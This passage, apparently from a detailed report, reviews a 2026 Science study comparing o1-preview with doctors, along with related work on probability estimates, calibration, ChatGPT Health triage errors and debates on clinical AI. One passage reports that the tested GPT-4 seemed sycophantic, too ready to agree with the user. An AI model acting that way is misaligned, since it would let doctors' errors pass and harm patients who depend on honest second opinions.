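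| After a positive result | 3 to 9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| After a negative result | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before the stress test | 1 to 4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After a positive result | 2 to 11% | 70% | 68.7% | 10.9% |
| After a negative result | 0.4 to 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Urinary infection, before the culture | 0 to 1% | 20% | 25.6% | 15% |
| After a positive result | 0 to 8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
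| After a negative result | 0 to 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Three of o1-preview's 12 median estimates fell within the reference range, compared with two of GPT-4's and none of the clinicians'. All the other medians were above the range except o1-preview's 2.8 percent for breast cancer, which was just below it.

Like the American clinicians, the 414 Istanbul doctors in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* guessed too high in all six of their scenarios. Morgan and colleagues suggest several causes, including neglect of how rare a disease is and vivid memories of missed diagnoses. Residents and academic doctors may also see sicker patients than the questions assumed. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and some doctors don't work with them at all.

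### A bad start and an overrated test

In the breast cancer case, the clinicians' median estimate of the probability of disease was 5 percent before the mammogram (odds of 5 to 95) and 50 percent after a positive result (even odds). That implies a likelihood ratio of 19, which is within the range of 13 to 33 that the evidence supports. o1-preview's estimate rose from 0.3 to 2.8 percent, which implies a ratio of about 10, slightly below that range.

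The clinicians' main error was therefore in estimating the probability of disease before the test. If they had started at 0.25 percent, a likelihood ratio of 19 would have given them a probability of 4.5 percent after the test, which is inside the reference range. Even a doctor who used a correct likelihood ratio would have reached between 41 and 63 percent when starting at 5 percent.

Ratios calculated from group medians are only indicative, because the median answers before and after a test may come from different people. When Morgan and colleagues calculated a ratio for each clinician, the median for a positive mammogram was 44, which means many clinicians also overrated the test. But even a ratio of 44 would have raised a probability of 0.25 percent to only about 10 percent, so the clinicians' estimates before the test remain the larger problem. Rounding also affects the ratios. If o1-preview's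 0.3 percent was really 0.25 percent, its ratio was about 11.5, and if it was 0.35 percent, about 8.

The clinicians also made little use of a negative mammogram. Their median ratio was 1.0, so the typical clinician's estimate didn't change. The evidence supports a ratio between 0.05 and 0.24, so a negative mammogram should cut the odds by at least three-quarters.

For the woman with chest pain, GPT-4's starting estimate of 2.5 percent was right, but it raised the estimate to 68.7 percent after a positive stress test. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 86. The true ratio is between 2.0 and 2.7, because many people without heart disease also test positive, so GPT-4 greatly overestimated how much the result should raise the probability. The clinicians' ratio was about 21, which was also far too high. Even if they had started from 2.7 percent, the middle of the reference range, they would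 have reached 37 percent. o1-preview started slightly too high, at 5 percent, and rose to 10.9 percent, a ratio of about 2.3, which is within the true range.

This was o1-preview's best result compared with the others, and it matters for treatment. In the survey, 78 percent of clinicians would have treated the woman for cardiac ischaemia after the positive test, although her chance of having it was at most 11 percent.

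### The infection that wasn't there

The reference probability of infection after a positive urine culture is at most 8.3 percent, but the clinicians' median estimate was 80 percent and each model's was 90 percent.

A urine culture detects bacteria, but many people carry bacteria in the bladder without being ill, a condition called asymptomatic bacteriuria. The man in the case had no pain or difficulty urinating, so the panel put his chance of an infection at no more than 1 percent, which a likelihood ratio of 9 raises to 8.3 percent. But the question asked about a urinary tract infection. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 took that description at face value, and o1-preview probably did the same. It also overrated the culture, since a ratio of 9 would have raised its own pretest estimate of 15 percent only to 61 percent.

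Some clinicians noticed the catch. A quarter of the clinicians answered 30 percent or lower, while the middle half of o1-preview's answers ranged from 77 to 95 percent. This was the only one of the 12 estimates on which the clinicians' average error was smaller than o1-preview's. Most clinicians still missed the catch, and 71 percent would have prescribed antibiotics.

The reference answer depends on whether bacteria without symptoms count as an infection, and Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have only gradually come to separate the two. Someone who counted foul-smelling urine as a symptom would start with a higher pretest probability. But with a likelihood ratio of 9, that probability would have to be 50 percent to reach 90 percent after the test, and neither the models nor the typical clinician started near that.

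The mistake is also some evidence that o1-preview had not memorised the survey's reference ranges. The cases and ranges had been public since 2021, well before the model's training data ended. If it had memorised the range for this question, it should have done much better, though it may have memorised others.

### Steady answers and right answers

Brodeur and colleagues measured accuracy by average error, the mean distance between an answer and the reference. They apparently used the middle of each range as the reference, so an answer inside the range could still count as slightly wrong. o1-preview's average error was lower than the clinicians' on 11 of the 12 estimates and lower than GPT-4's on 10, though some of the differences were tiny.

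Across all 12, the average error was about 16 points for o1-preview, 23 for GPT-4 and 31 for the clinicians. Without the positive stress test, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from about 7 points to 3. Brodeur and colleagues write in *Science* that o1-preview did "modestly" better than GPT-4, which is about right, although an earlier version of the paper reported no improvement on this task.

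Part of both models' advantage over the clinicians comes from giving similar answers every time. Before the urine culture, GPT-4's median was further from the truth than the clinicians', yet its average error was smaller, which Rodman and colleagues attribute to the narrower spread of its answers. Suppose the true probability is 1 percent and three doctors say 5, 20 and 80 percent. Their median is 20 percent and their average error is 34 points. A model that says 26 percent every time has an average error of 25 points, even though its answer is further from the truth than the doctors' median.

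The two spreads also measure different things. The clinicians were 553 people with different training, experience and patients. The 100 answers from o1-preview came from one model and differ only because an LLM picks its words partly at random. Another 1,000 answers would give a more precise estimate of the model's typical answer but add no medical knowledge. Consistent answers can also be wrong. For the positive urine culture, the middle half of GPT-4's answers ran from 90 to 95 percent, far from the correct probability.

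Consistency still has some value for patients, since two people with the same symptoms should get the same estimate. It also makes errors easier to find and correct. But until someone corrects an error, it affects every patient with the same medical problem, whereas a patient who consults a second doctor may well get a different estimate.

Allen Li, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, lists this experiment among those in which AI's advantage is small or absent, because everyone overestimated rare conditions. The 2025 figures don't fit that description well. o1-preview did not overestimate breast cancer before the mammogram or after a positive one, and its overall error was about half the clinicians'. Longer answers can't score higher when the answer is a probability, so this result also counts against his view that the scoring explains most of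 o1-preview's success. His complaint about historical controls does apply, since a doctor with a risk calculator and time to use it would probably have done better than the clinicians in the survey.

### Can newer models judge their own certainty?

Five questions can show that a model overrates a stress test, but not whether its probabilities are reliable in general. Researchers assess that by checking calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the predictions to which it gives an 80 percent chance come true.

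An LLM computes a probability for each word that might come next. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* argues against treating these as pretest probabilities. The word "pneumonia" may have a high probability because doctors often write it after "cough and fever", but that frequency is different from the share of patients with a cough and fever who have pneumonia.

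A test from October 2026 shows how poorly calibration can carry over from one task to another. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, studied a new class of model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives each a probability, without writing any text. They measured overconfidence as

overconfidence = average probability given to the chosen answer − share of answers that were right

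On 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training examinations, a model called Jev scored almost exactly zero, which is ideal. On 52 diagnostic vignettes, it gave its answers an average probability of 66 percent, but only 50 percent were right. A hospital might want to accept any answer with a probability of at least 90 percent and send the rest to a doctor. Of the answers that met this threshold, 98.5 percent were right on the examination questions and 85 percent on the vignettes. The 85 percent figure is weaker evidence than the overconfidence across all 52 vignettes, because it rests on only 13 answers, 11 of them right.

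OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, tested in the same way, was right on 21 of the 22 vignettes where its confidence was at least 90 percent. GPT-6 Sol, which writes out its probabilities as o1-preview did, was the most accurate model on both sets. None of the specialised models was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol by enough to matter in practice.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied how models revise an estimate as a patient's condition changes. They gave eight open models the records of 2,000 intensive care patients in stages and asked for each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Seeing its own previous estimate made the main model, Qwen3-8B, less accurate in 46 percent of later assessments and more accurate in 30 percent. All eight models had larger average errors when they could see their earlier estimates.

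Zeng and Zhang also gave Qwen3-8B invented previous estimates. Raising these from 10 to 90 percent, with the current findings unchanged, raised its new estimate by 26 points. Bayes' rule requires a starting probability to affect the result, so this shift isn't in itself a failure, although they treat it as one. If the findings favoured neither outcome, the estimate should rise by the full 80 points. The problem is that the starting probability was invented and the model had no way to detect this. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. That isn't necessarily an error either, because a drop in oxygen may be more informative than an equal rise. The models were small and could barely predict which patients would need a ventilator, so the results are weak evidence about leading models.

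A stated probability is also of little use if the model ignores it when recommending treatment. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a disease in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 30 percent chance of a disease but recommends treating only half of them. If the disease turns out to be more common in that half, the model's decisions used information that its 30 percent estimate left out. The paper found such gaps between probabilities and decisions, though they were small for the strongest models. The experiment with o1-preview covered only probabilities, so nobody knows whether the model would still have recommended the treatment that most clinicians chose for the woman with chest pain after giving her a probability of 10.9 percent.

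## From the 2024 preprint to the 2026 paper

The results on written cases had been public for more than 16 months when *Science* published them. The team posted its first preprint, a version released before peer review, on 14 December 2024 and a heavily revised one in June 2025. The revision added the emergency patients and claimed "superhuman" ability in every experiment, but the team dropped that word for *Science*. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had replaced both models it studied.

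### Tests the doctors had already taken

The first preprint came three months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The team could work this fast because it had spent the previous year and a half comparing GPT-4 with doctors, so it already had cases, scoring rules and human scores.

| Test | When the earlier answers were collected | Whose answers they were |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM puzzles | 2023 | GPT-4 |
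| Virtual patients | August 2023 for GPT-4 | GPT-4, 21 attendings, 18 residents |
| Probability estimates | 21 October 2023 for GPT-4, 2018 and 2019 for the clinicians | GPT-4, 553 clinicians |
| Unpublished cases | 29 November to 29 December 2023 | GPT-4, 50 doctors |
| Management cases | 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024 for the doctors | GPT-4, 92 doctors |

The date for the virtual patients comes from HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024). Rodman and colleagues ran GPT-4 for the probability cases on a single day. Adam Rodman co-authored all five GPT-4 studies, and Daniel Morgan, who led the survey of clinicians, later joined the o1-preview study.

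Reusing the tests also narrowed the question. Goh and colleagues designed both of their trials mainly to find out whether GPT-4 helped doctors. Brodeur and colleagues repeated only the part without doctors, testing o1-preview alone. They list this among their study's limitations, noting that some of the original experiments had people working with the AI.

### From "no improvement" to "superhuman"

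The first preprint had five experiments and no emergency patients. Its title already called the model's performance superhuman, but its abstract reported no improvement in the probability estimates or the triage differentials, in which the researchers had counted diagnoses that must not be missed.

The June 2025 version added 79 emergency patients and, according to its abstract, the LLM displayed superhuman abilities "in all experiments". The two abstracts don't really conflict on the probability estimates. The first compared o1-preview with GPT-4, which it hardly beat, while "superhuman" in the second compares it with the clinicians, whom it clearly beat.

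The 2025 abstract is harder to defend on the triage differentials, which it still lists as a separate experiment even though o1-preview had no significant lead there. The emergency patients were valuable new evidence, but they didn't change that result, which came from virtual patients.

### What changed before publication

The team submitted the paper to *Science* on 2 June 2025, and the journal accepted it on 23 February 2026. The second preprint also dates from June 2025, so it is probably close to what the reviewers first read.

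| | June 2025 version | *Science*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Superhuman performance of a large language model…" | "Performance of a large language model…" |
| Claim about all experiments | "Superhuman" abilities | Better than the physician baselines |
| Emergency patients | 79 | 76 |
| o1's success at triage | 65.8% (52 patients) | 67.1% (51 patients) |
| o1-preview's management answers | 5, one per case | 15, three per case |
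| Median management score | 86% | 89% |
| Doctors' management cases, with and without GPT-4 | 176 and 199 | 178 and 197 |
| Lack of clear improvement on earlier models | Not among the limitations | A limitation, citing cannot-miss diagnoses and the unpublished cases |
| Limits of text-only evidence | Narrower discussion | Also covers sounds, images and cases that clinicians have tidied up |
| Long answers as a possible reason for high scores | Mentioned | Not among the limitations |

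The main text in *Science* gives no reason for leaving out three emergency patients. The 79-patient version had three missing lists of diagnoses and the 76-patient version apparently has one, so two of the missing lists probably belonged to patients the team excluded. Missing lists could therefore explain at most two of the three exclusions.

Excluding three patients had little effect on o1's score, since removing any three of the original 79 would have left its triage score between 64.5 and 68.4 percent. If the raters' scores stayed the same, o1 had succeeded on one of the excluded patients and failed on the other two.

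The rise in the management score doesn't mean that the model got better either. With one answer per case, the median of 86 percent was the score on the middle case of five. The median of 15 answers is less affected by chance variation in the model's answers, but it still comes from the same five cases.

The new counts for the doctors correct an inconsistency in the original trial. The text of *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives 176 and 199 cases, but its main results table gives 178 and 197. Both pairs add up to 375, and the *Science* paper uses the pair from the table.

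Any of these changes could have come from reviewers, editors or the researchers themselves. Most of them made the claims more modest without changing the evidence. The only new data in the table are the extra management answers. The basic design also stayed the same. The emergency test still used two internists as the human competitors, and the raters of the written cases still knew they were scoring o1-preview.

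The team collected extra answers for the management test, where o1-preview's lead was already clear, but not for the six unpublished cases, where the result was borderline. It also dropped the caveat about long answers and still overstated the results in the abstract by claiming that the model beat doctors in every experiment.

The editor's summary printed with the paper by Brodeur and colleagues describes a model pitted "directly against hundreds of physicians", although all but two of those physicians had answered the questions for earlier studies.

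### Nineteen months after release

The paper appeared 595 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. The team posted the first preprint 93 days after the release and submitted the paper 170 days later. Review and revision took 266 days, less than half of the total, and the journal's final preparations took 66. Other researchers could read most of the results in the preprints long before the paper came out.

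The results would have been about old models even if the journal had published them much faster. The finished o1 replaced o1-preview nine days before the first preprint, and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, before the team first submitted the paper to *Science*. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that newer models have "supplanted" o1-preview and expect them to perform at least as well.

If they are right, the best current model would score at least as high as o1's 67 percent at triage with the same notes. That is reasonable to infer, given how much o1-preview improved on GPT-4 in the NEJM puzzles and the management cases. Aldo Faisal told the Science Media Centre that "each generation of frontier models [the most capable available] outperforms the last".

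The lower bound applies to average scores, though, not to each patient. On the 70 NEJM puzzles that both models attempted, o1-preview had a higher Bond score than GPT-4 on 17 and a lower one on five, so nearly a quarter of the scores that changed got worse. A hospital that switched to a newer model could likewise make more correct diagnoses overall but miss some that the older model got right.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored so close to the maximum on the virtual patients' notes and the unpublished cases that a much better model could hardly score higher. Faisal thinks models have "saturated" these benchmarks, meaning that the scores can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

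### Current models and the same old objections

Recent models do well in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, but their performance settles little. Vishwanath's *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* compared general-purpose LLMs with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools made for clinicians. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

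One part of the study used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked an in-house version of GPT during routine care. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received three ratings, from 1 to 4, on each of four qualities, including correctness and safety.

| System | Average rating out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
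| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 doctors ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. Their agreement on the full ranking of six systems, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings. These are good ratings on questions from real work. But no doctors wrote answers for comparison, so the study can't show whether current models have a bigger lead over doctors than o1 had. The questions may also suit chatbots, since clinicians had chosen to ask a chatbot those questions.

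This test exists because a reviewer objected to the evaluation in the first manuscript. The reviewers' reports, which *Nature Medicine* published, show that the manuscript relied on 1,000 questions from two public benchmarks. OpenAI had developed one of these, HealthBench, and only an OpenAI model graded the answers to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. The reviewer accepted that the high scores might be "directionally correct" but considered the evaluation fundamentally flawed. No doctors had rated the answers blind, the models might have seen the questions in training, and nobody had checked for harmful advice.

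Vishwanath's team addressed these objections mainly with new questions, ratings from blinded doctors, and a panel of three models from different companies to grade HealthBench. By the final version, the team had also moved to newer models, which did not address the objections. The reviewer still wanted the doctors' ratings to be the main evidence and asked why the model versions had changed. Updating the models during review keeps a paper current, but it also changes the results while reviewers are assessing them. In a news article for the medical publisher JMIR, Spichak described the study as contested.

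A newer model's score would make the Boston emergency test somewhat more conclusive. Suppose a current model succeeded on 61 of the 76 patients at triage, or 80 percent. Physician 1 succeeded on 42. Even if their successes overlapped as little as possible, the P value would be about 0.01, so chance in the choice of patients would no longer plausibly explain the model's lead. With o1's 51 successes, the same worst case gives a P value of 0.30.

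But the model would still have beaten only two internists, on a sample that excludes everyone who went home. On the management cases, a higher score could simply come from a longer answer. A study with more doctors, a broader sample and blinded raters would address these objections, and o1 would be good enough for it.

The doctors' scores are also becoming dated. Many of the doctors who worked on the unpublished cases in late 2023 had hardly used an LLM. Spichak reports that more than 80 percent of physicians now use AI tools in their practice, though not necessarily for diagnosis. Testing a new model on the old cases would compare it with doctors who worked before most physicians had such tools.

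## Views on what the study means for clinical use

Hardly anyone who commented on the study wants hospitals to ignore AI or replace doctors with it, but commentators disagree about how far its role should go between those extremes. *Science* published the paper alongside a commentary titled *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?* by Ashley Hopkins, who leads a cancer epidemiology laboratory at Flinders University in Australia, and Erik Cornelisse, a PhD candidate there.

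### From passing tests to treating patients

Hopkins and Cornelisse accept the main result. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks*, Hopkins says AI now reasons through clinical problems about as well as doctors, notably on the scenarios medical schools use to train them. But a doctor who does well on those scenarios still has to examine patients, listen to them, understand their circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome. Hopkins and Cornelisse think current AI can't safely do these things alone. They would use it to support doctors, particularly in busy, high-pressure settings.

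They propose certifying AI in stages, much as doctors are trained. A system would begin as a knowledge assistant, then work under supervision, and only later gain more autonomy. At each stage, they want evidence that it is effective, safe, and fair to different groups of patients. Cornelisse told Flinders University that algorithms trained on unrepresentative data can amplify existing problems, and Hopkins wants success measured by whether patient outcomes improve.

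Under this scheme, the *Science* study provides evidence for the first stage but little for the second, because no treating doctor saw o1's lists. The comparison with medical training is also imperfect because companies replace their models every few months, so the model in use may not be the one that was tested. A certificate would have to apply to one version of a model, and someone would have to decide how much of the testing to repeat after each update.

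### A chatbot that advised waiting

Hopkins and Cornelisse cite, as a warning, an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 percent of emergencies.

The team, at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 versions had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race or gender, added a barrier to getting care, or added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within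 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had chosen the right answers using medical guidelines, and agreed closely (kappa 0.90).

The 52 percent comes from only four of the vignettes, those with the emergency department as the single correct answer. They described worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each had 16 variations, which produced 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, all advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

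The variations add less information than their number suggests, because ChatGPT Health tended to answer all 16 versions of a vignette alike. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number per vignette, and ρ measures how similar the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more similar than chance) to 1 (identical). For these emergencies ρ is about 0.62, so the 64 answers give about as much information as six independent ones. A 95 percent interval based on six answers runs from roughly 20 to 80 percent.

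In response to a journal reviewer's concern about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook cases (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health answered correctly all 128 times. If all six illnesses count equally, the under-triage rate is 17 percent (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot fails in real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the illnesses to match what patients ask about.

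The individual failures are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case with test results, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but its answer was that the patient could still speak in full sentences and didn't need emergency care. In the diabetic case, it identified early ketoacidosis but recommended outpatient treatment. Such an answer would get full marks on the Bond scale because it names the disease, but following it could kill the patient. This is the evaluation's strongest support for Hopkins and Cornelisse's argument that diagnostic accuracy doesn't make a system safe.

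The chatbot also recommended too much care. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it told about 64 percent of the patients who only needed rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment. A banner with the number of a suicide crisis line appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared less reliably when the patient had described a method.

### What the answer format did

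OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gives a misleading picture of its performance. The company also says the product isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. Bower's criticism of the design has some merit, because the prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick a category even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the hedged advice it might otherwise give.

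In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work, so they gave six other leading models the 60 vignettes without the 16 variations. They used both the original wording and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and asked for the answer either as a single letter or in ordinary prose. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

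| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| As a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Critics had suspected that requiring ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter made it look worse than it was, but for these models, the requirement made the results look better. In prose, they typically told the diabetic patient to check their blood sugar, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The scale has no category for same-day care, and the two LLMs that graded the prose often put such advice under "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a failure. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers considered two such answers safe.

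A test's format can also lower a model's score. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. In an earlier version of their paper, they blamed the format rather than the models' ability. They have since narrowed that claim, because asking for prose may change the advice a model gives as well as how that advice is graded.

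Their data also show that the format can't be the whole explanation. The next table compares ChatGPT Health with the six models on the original prompt, which includes the letters. The figures for ChatGPT Health follow from the totals in the two papers.

| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, answers too low | Six other models, answers too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
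| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

Most models failed the first case, but the doctor who checked the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for this patient. On the second case, ChatGPT Health was usually wrong and the other models never were, although the prompt had the same format. The variations may explain some of the gap, since only ChatGPT Health was tested on them, but it also got the plain version wrong. Either the model behind the product or the way OpenAI had set it up probably made it worse at this.

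The evaluation gives good reason for caution about one product as it was in January 2026, but it can't reliably estimate how often AI misses emergencies. It also involved patients acting on advice with no doctor in between, which is not the use the Boston researchers have in mind.

### A second set of eyes

In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Adam Rodman proposes an AI system that would run in the background, checking patients' electronic records for diagnostic errors or missed opportunities before they cause harm. In June he told Narang that this was the most obvious use of the technology. The system could automatically alert a doctor who seems to be heading in the wrong direction, or it could offer a second opinion. Rodman suggests second opinions because patients generally get better care when their doctors consult colleagues.

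Alerts have to be right often enough for doctors to keep reading them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 admitted patients have the wrong working diagnosis, and the system flags 40 of those 50.

| Correctly diagnosed patients flagged by mistake | False alarms | Total alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 950 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| 2% of 950 | 19 | 59 | 68% |

In the first row, a doctor who investigates every alert finds nothing wrong seven times out of ten, and may soon stop investigating. The emergency experiment can't show which row is closer to the truth. It measured how often o1's list included the right disease, but an alert system has to detect when the doctor's diagnosis is wrong. Flagging every disagreement wouldn't work, because o1's own list was wrong for 14 of the 76 patients at admission.

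Arjun Manrai, another senior author, told Harvard Magazine that models can be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. The version of GPT-4 that Everett and colleagues tested seemed to have this tendency, which would make a system miss the errors Rodman wants to catch. Running the system in the background doesn't remove the problem, because the record already contains the doctor's opinion, which is hard to separate from the findings in free-text notes.

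Rodman and Manrai both reject replacing doctors. Rodman objects to what he calls "AI doctor companies", which would operate with little or no supervision by doctors, and says the results don't support them. Manrai told Michigan Public that he expects some companies to use the results to justify cutting doctors out anyway. He also thinks that people facing life-or-death decisions want another person to guide them. Better diagnostic scores wouldn't refute that claim about patients' preferences, though surveys of patients might.

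### Ready, but for what?

David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, was the most optimistic of the outside doctors. He told Michigan Public that the technology is quite accurate and "possibly ready for prime time". He thinks the open question is how to bring it into clinical work in a way that improves care. He also said that naming a tricky final diagnosis isn't typical of medicine, where outcomes are subtler and more varied.

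The hypothetical woman with the blood clot shows what he means by a workflow problem. If the AI's list appears at triage, it might get her seen sooner, but it could also make the doctor focus on a clot before anyone has examined her. If it appears after the scan, it can't cause that mistake, but it is nearly useless. The hospital would have to decide who sees the list first, whether that person must respond, and what they stop doing to make time for it, and testing the AI's accuracy on old records doesn't resolve any of these issues.

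Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that he opposes both a ban on the systems and "casual use" of them. He wants them tested as second opinions in real clinical settings and judged by whether care becomes better, safer and quicker. He declared that he and the paper's senior authors are editors at *NEJM AI*.

In *AI in the Emergency Department*, Harrison worries about casual use, citing a Royal College of Physicians survey in which 16 percent of UK doctors used AI tools in clinical practice every day and another 15 percent every week. Many hospitals haven't worked out how to assess the tools or notice when they cause harm. Harrison also thinks "a human in the loop" means little until someone specifies which human, in which loop, and with what authority. A doctor's power to overrule the AI isn't a safety system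 by itself, because somebody still has to choose the tools, control changes to them and spot when one starts to fail.

Doctors may not reliably overrule an AI they disagree with. In a December 2025 study reported by Fortune (2026), 67 percent of doctors who had first recommended against treating a patient changed their minds after an AI recommended treatment. Whether or not the AI was right, a doctor who usually gives in is a weak check on it.

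Aldo Faisal told the Science Media Centre that nobody can fully audit a closed commercial model whose training data is a trade secret. He wants open models that outsiders can inspect, and his own project, Nightingale AI, aims to build one.

The argument still has merit. With access to o1-preview's training data, researchers could have checked whether it contained the NEJM's solutions, instead of inferring this from 34 later cases. A hospital could also keep an open model unchanged indefinitely. Ramaswamy and colleagues couldn't be sure that the ChatGPT Health they tested on 27 January was the same version they had tested on 9 to 11 January. But openness doesn't make a model accurate, and nobody can yet tell from a model's internal workings how reliable a diagnosis is. An open model would need the same trials as a closed one, and Faisal himself says that a second opinion at triage should wait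 for those trials.

### The case for moving faster

Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients, since many are already misdiagnosed without it. Topol (2026) writes that the medical community tends to minimise its errors, and cites an estimate from Johns Hopkins researchers that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables nearly 800,000 Americans a year. If AI second opinions prevented 1 percent of that harm, they would spare about 8,000 people a year from death or permanent disability. On this view, critics should compare AI with the care that tired doctors give overnight, rather than with ideal care.

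Other patients can't get a doctor at all. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use AI tools because care is expensive and hard to find. He calls the advice much better than nothing and better than "what you would get from your second cousin" (Riddle, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). About 70 percent of health conversations take place outside clinic hours, and 580,000 messages a week come from places far from a hospital, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026).

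A clinic that opens 45 hours a week is closed for 73 percent of the week, so the 70 percent figure is roughly what one would expect if people asked questions evenly throughout the week. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, so messages from remote places are at most about 0.2 percent of the total. However, the people who send them may have no better source of advice.

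It is less clear that the advice helps. In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who consulted a chatbot chose the right next step 43 percent of the time, and did no better than those who used whatever they normally would. Rodman, who otherwise supports patients using AI, advises against using it to decide whether something is an emergency. He told Riddle that the good times to use it are just before or after seeing a doctor, which doesn't help people who can't see one.

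Elizabeth Nolan Brown writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that AI could assist doctors and perhaps improve outcomes "if we let them", and points to laws in Nevada and Illinois that restrict its use. But those laws concern mental health care and wouldn't stop a hospital from using o1 for a second opinion on chest pain.

### Evidence, responsibility and delay

Harrison, Faisal, Manrai and Reich all want trials with real patients, so they disagree less about evidence than their tone suggests. Reich thinks such trials are very hard to design, and Manrai wants them to begin now. Wachter is already willing to recommend the tools to patients. These views differ partly because each compares AI with something different. A hospital that adds an AI second opinion to ordinary care needs to know that it won't make good care worse, while someone with no doctor needs to know only that the chatbot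 is better than nothing. A chatbot fails even that lower standard if a person with severe asthma stays at home because of its advice.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when no doctor is involved. When a doctor asks o1 for a second opinion, the doctor still makes the decision and answers for it. Rodman's alerts would complicate this, because a hospital would have a record of every correct warning a doctor dismissed. Faisal says a consumer chatbot has no regulatory status and no liability when it is wrong. A court may have to decide whether he is right about liability. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a case that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

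The cost of delay depends on a number that the *Science* study didn't measure:

cost of delay = patients per year × years of delay × net benefit per patient

The number of patients is huge, which is why the case for adopting AI quickly sounds persuasive. But AI could do more harm than good if false alarms and misplaced trust outweigh the errors it catches, and with so many patients, rapid adoption would then do widespread harm. Hospitals could test for this without delaying adoption everywhere. Few can introduce a new system on every ward at once, so a hospital could choose the order at random and compare the wards that already have the system with those still waiting.

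## Tests with patients and working clinicians

The *Science* abstract, as quoted by MedicalBrief, ends with a call for prospective trials, which follow patients during their care rather than using old records. A few such tests now have results. In Kenya, clinicians with an AI checking their work wrote better notes and apparently made fewer errors, but their patients have not been shown to recover significantly better. As of early December 2026, no randomised trial of an LLM in an emergency department appears to have published patient outcomes.

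### An AI interview before the appointment

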